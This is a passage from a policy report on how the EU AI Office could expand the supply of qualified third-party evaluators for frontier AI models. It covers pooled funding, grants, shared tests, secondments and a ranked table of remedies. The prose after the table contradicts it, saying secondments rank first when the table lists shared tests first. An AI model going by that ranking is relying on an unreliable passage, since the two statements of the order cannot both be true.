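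A provisional list would be faster. The AI Office could list evaluators for one risk at a time, based on their published work and a check of their security, and review each entry after a year. It could build on the method it has already proposed for scoring evaluators on their qualifications and independence.

### Pooled funding

Even with accreditation, each provider would still pay its own evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie propose an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay the evaluators instead, so a company could not drop one for writing a critical report. Each leading AI company would pay in 0.05 percent of its capital expenditure on general-purpose AI, which they estimate at about $10 million to $50 million per company. Large American companies pay their financial auditors roughly the same amount.

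The plan includes several safeguards:

- An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society.
- Evaluators would need a record of adversarial testing and strong internal security.
- The fund would keep a list of approved methods and revise it as the technology changed.
- Evaluators would rotate after a set period with the same company.
- Evaluators could report interference through a protected channel, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions.

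If eight companies each paid $20 million a year, the fund would have $160 million a year. At $800,000 per evaluator per year, which allows for salaries like METR's plus computing and overheads, that would pay for 200 person-years. The earlier middle case with long assessments had 160 person-years. The fund could also pay evaluators to keep staff free for busy periods, which no single client has much reason to do.

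The main objection to a new fund is that it might mostly raise salaries and move the same people between evaluators, because money is not the tightest limit at the moment. METR has struggled to hire despite its recent donations. A fund would do more for smaller organisations and for risks that donors neglect, such as manipulation.

Companies could also weaken the fund by leaving it or paying less. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, should recruit the founding members and provide the initial funding, although evaluators would be examining its members' models. Independent management reduces this conflict of interest, but the companies would still decide how much access the fund's evaluators got.

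### Public grants and contracts

Governments can pay for things that a single client has no reason to fund, such as secure rooms, laboratory studies and staff training. The EU did this for medical devices through its 2022 health programme, which included a call for projects to build the capacity of new and existing notified bodies. By then, however, thousands of old certificates had expired or were about to. For AI, Soder and Oueslati want the AI Office and member states to use competitions and grants, and to consider building or expanding state testing bodies.

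Forty new evaluators at €150,000 a year each would cost €18 million over three years, which is modest by the standards of the AI industry and about twice the value of the AI Office's existing €9.08 million tender. However, €150,000 is far below what METR pays, so the jobs would mostly attract people who want to live in Europe or who come from universities.

Public contracts that go to existing evaluators, such as the AI Office's contract with SecureBio, don't add to the supply. A grant would do more if the recipient had to hire people from outside the field, train them, and offer their services to providers.

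### A firm requirement for outside testing

A firm duty to test would encourage new evaluators to enter the market, as Soder and Oueslati argued when they proposed the four-week search. They also expected a larger market to lower prices, which would help small providers that can't afford their own experts in every risk.

The two precedents support this argument only in part. The DSA's yearly audit requirement brought auditors into the market in time for the first audits. Medical device manufacturers also knew for years that they would need new certificates, but notified bodies still lacked enough capacity. The difference is probably how easily existing staff could take on the work. A firm requirement would therefore work best for cyber offence and manipulation, where security companies and social scientists already have many of the skills, and would do less for loss of control.

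The AI Office could tighten the rules on searches through the guidance described earlier, without a new law. This would cost the office little, and the largest providers could easily pay for the extra testing.

Fear of legal claims may still keep some evaluators out. According to Fathom, it is almost entirely unsettled who would be liable if an AI system passed an independent evaluation and later caused harm. A university might decide that a single contract is not worth the risk. The EU could clarify who is liable, or the AI Office could encourage insurers to develop cover for evaluators.

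The strongest objection to a firm requirement is that it might create demand for evaluators regardless of their quality. A provider that only wants to satisfy the rule has reason to choose the quickest and least critical evaluator. The AI Office would have to check the quality of evaluations as well as whether they took place.

### Shared tests and joint evaluations

Evaluators currently spend much of their time building tests that others may already have built. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024), a working paper by researchers at the research organisations RAND and Interface, proposes making evaluations portable, so that different organisations can run the same test with little extra engineering. It cites existing examples, including METR's Task Standard, a common format for test tasks, and Inspect, UK AISI's software for running and scoring evaluations.

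If evaluators shared tests, the same people could do the work in less time. If designing and building a test takes half of the 80 person-days assumed earlier for a short assessment, five evaluators working separately for five providers would need 5 × 80 = 400 person-days. With a shared test, they would need 40 person-days to build it and 5 × 40 = 200 to run it, for a total of 240, or 40 percent less. The saving would be smaller if they had to adapt the test to each model.

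In a joint evaluation, one team would test several providers' models together, as METR did with four companies in its May 2026 assessment. This would save time and make the results easier to compare. Brown told Fathom that comparing firms' figures is hard if each invents its own tests.

Sharing tests would make it more likely that questions leak into training data and that several evaluators make the same mistake. Evaluators could reduce both risks by sharing the software but keeping some questions private, and by having a second team design its own test for the most dangerous models.

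Someone would also have to maintain the tests. Paskov and colleagues propose a taskforce of vetted independent researchers, perhaps within the Scientific Panel, to keep the standards up to date. They warn that overly rigid standards could hold the field back. A small taskforce would cost little, but its members would probably be people who already run evaluations.

Sharing helps least with embedded evaluation, where little of the work carries over from one company to the next.

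### Secondment and training

Training is the most direct way to add evaluators. In a secondment, a virologist might spend six months at SecureBio, or a security engineer at Irregular, and then take the methods back to their own organisation. Member states could pay the salary and the host would provide supervision.

The main drawback of training more evaluators is that supervision takes experienced ones away from testing. If, hypothetically, ten experienced evaluators each trained two people a year and spent a quarter of their time doing it, the field would lose 2.5 person-years of testing and gain 20 trained people. That would be a large addition, since the middle case with short assessments requires about 29 person-years, though some trainees would leave for better-paid jobs at AI companies.

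Training should also teach auditors to test models and machine-learning engineers to write defensible reports. According to Fathom, the expertise is split between people who understand independence, evidence and formal opinions, and people who understand how AI systems fail. Teaching either group what it lacks would produce useful evaluators sooner than teaching newcomers both.

AI companies could also lend staff, who know best how frontier models are trained, to teach evaluators about training and monitoring. These staff could leave the testing to others, since someone who expects to return to OpenAI can't credibly judge OpenAI's models.

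### How high should the bar be?

How the AI Office interprets "adequately qualified" will affect all of these remedies. If it interprets the phrase strictly, fewer evaluators will miss a model's capabilities through lack of skill and wrongly reassure its provider. But fewer organisations will qualify, each will have a longer queue, and more providers will be able to claim the exemption. If it interprets the phrase loosely, more organisations will enter the market, and some of them will test only superficially. Their work might resemble the first DSA audits, which had long reports, vague descriptions of methods and companies' own definitions as the standard.

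A poor evaluation could be worse than none. The Code requires a provider that finds no evaluator to allow for added uncertainty, but it does not explicitly require this of a provider with a weak evaluator. The provider with a weak evaluator might therefore keep a narrower safety margin than the one with none, although it knows little more about its model.

The qualifications required of an evaluator could depend on how close a model is to a dangerous level. For a model well below that level, a fairly new evaluator could rerun some of the provider's tests and check the results. For a model close to it, the AI Office could expect an evaluator with a proven record that designs its own tests. This would free the most experienced people to test the models closest to a dangerous level and give newcomers a way to build a record.

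The AI Office could also rely less on entry requirements and examine evaluators' work more closely. It could ask them to describe each test in enough detail for another specialist to judge it. If a provider replaced an evaluator after a critical report, as X did with its auditor, the office could ask the provider why.

### What the providers want

In its report on member companies' practices for third-party assessments, the Frontier Model Forum agrees that few organisations can do rigorous and secure assessments and that experts with both kinds of knowledge are scarce. It calls for accreditation, training programmes, shared methods, secure places to test dangerous capabilities and sustainable funding. Most of the remedies above are therefore uncontroversial among the companies that would use them.

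The disagreement is about whether to require outside testing. The Forum wants outside assessment "where appropriate", as a complement to companies' own testing. Under this approach, developers would choose when to involve outsiders and how deeply, depending on the model and the risk. This might put scarce evaluators where they are most useful, but new evaluators would have no assurance of being hired, and companies would decide how closely outsiders examine them.

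The Forum distinguishes three purposes of outside assessment: confirming a company's results, for example by rerunning its tests; testing the model with the evaluator's own methods; and supplementing the company's staff by designing tests for internal use. Supplementing staff might not count as independent external evaluation under the Code, because the company could still control the conclusions. Confirming results probably would count if the evaluator reran the tests and reached its own view, but only reviewing the company's documents might not.

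The Forum is right that results from different assessors are hard to compare. Assessors structure their tests differently and have no common technical standards, so a provider can struggle to tell whether two assessors disagree about the model or only used different methods. This strengthens the case for shared tests.

### Which remedies could add capacity soonest?

The table ranks the remedies by how soon they could help. The times are rough estimates that assume work starts in early 2027.

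| Rank | Remedy | First useful effect | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shared tests and joint evaluations | Within six months | The software exists, and the same staff could test more models |
| 2 | Provisional shortlist | Six months to a year | The AI Office already knows many candidates and has a draft scoring system |
| 3 | Firmer requirement, through guidance | About a year | The DSA's auditors took about this long to enter the market |
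| 4 | Secondment and training | One to two years | Trainees need experience before they can lead an evaluation |
| 5 | Public grants and contracts | One to two years | Governments have to invite bids before the winners can hire |
| 6 | Pooled funding | Two years or more | Competing companies would first have to agree on the rules |
| 7 | Full accreditation | Two to three years | Notified bodies waited more than two years on average |

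Secondments rank first because an evaluator could accept a visitor without waiting for a public competition. Training and grants overlap. Pooled funding might rank higher if donors lost interest, since evaluators would then quickly need another source of income.

The three quickest remedies mostly use people who already have some of the skills, which limits how much they can help. The AI Office should probably start on training at the same time, because training will take longest to produce results in the areas where the shortage is worst. Someone who began a secondment in early 2027 might be ready to lead a loss-of-control evaluation in 2029. Evaluators for nuclear and some chemical risks would also need security clearances, which none of these remedies would speed up.
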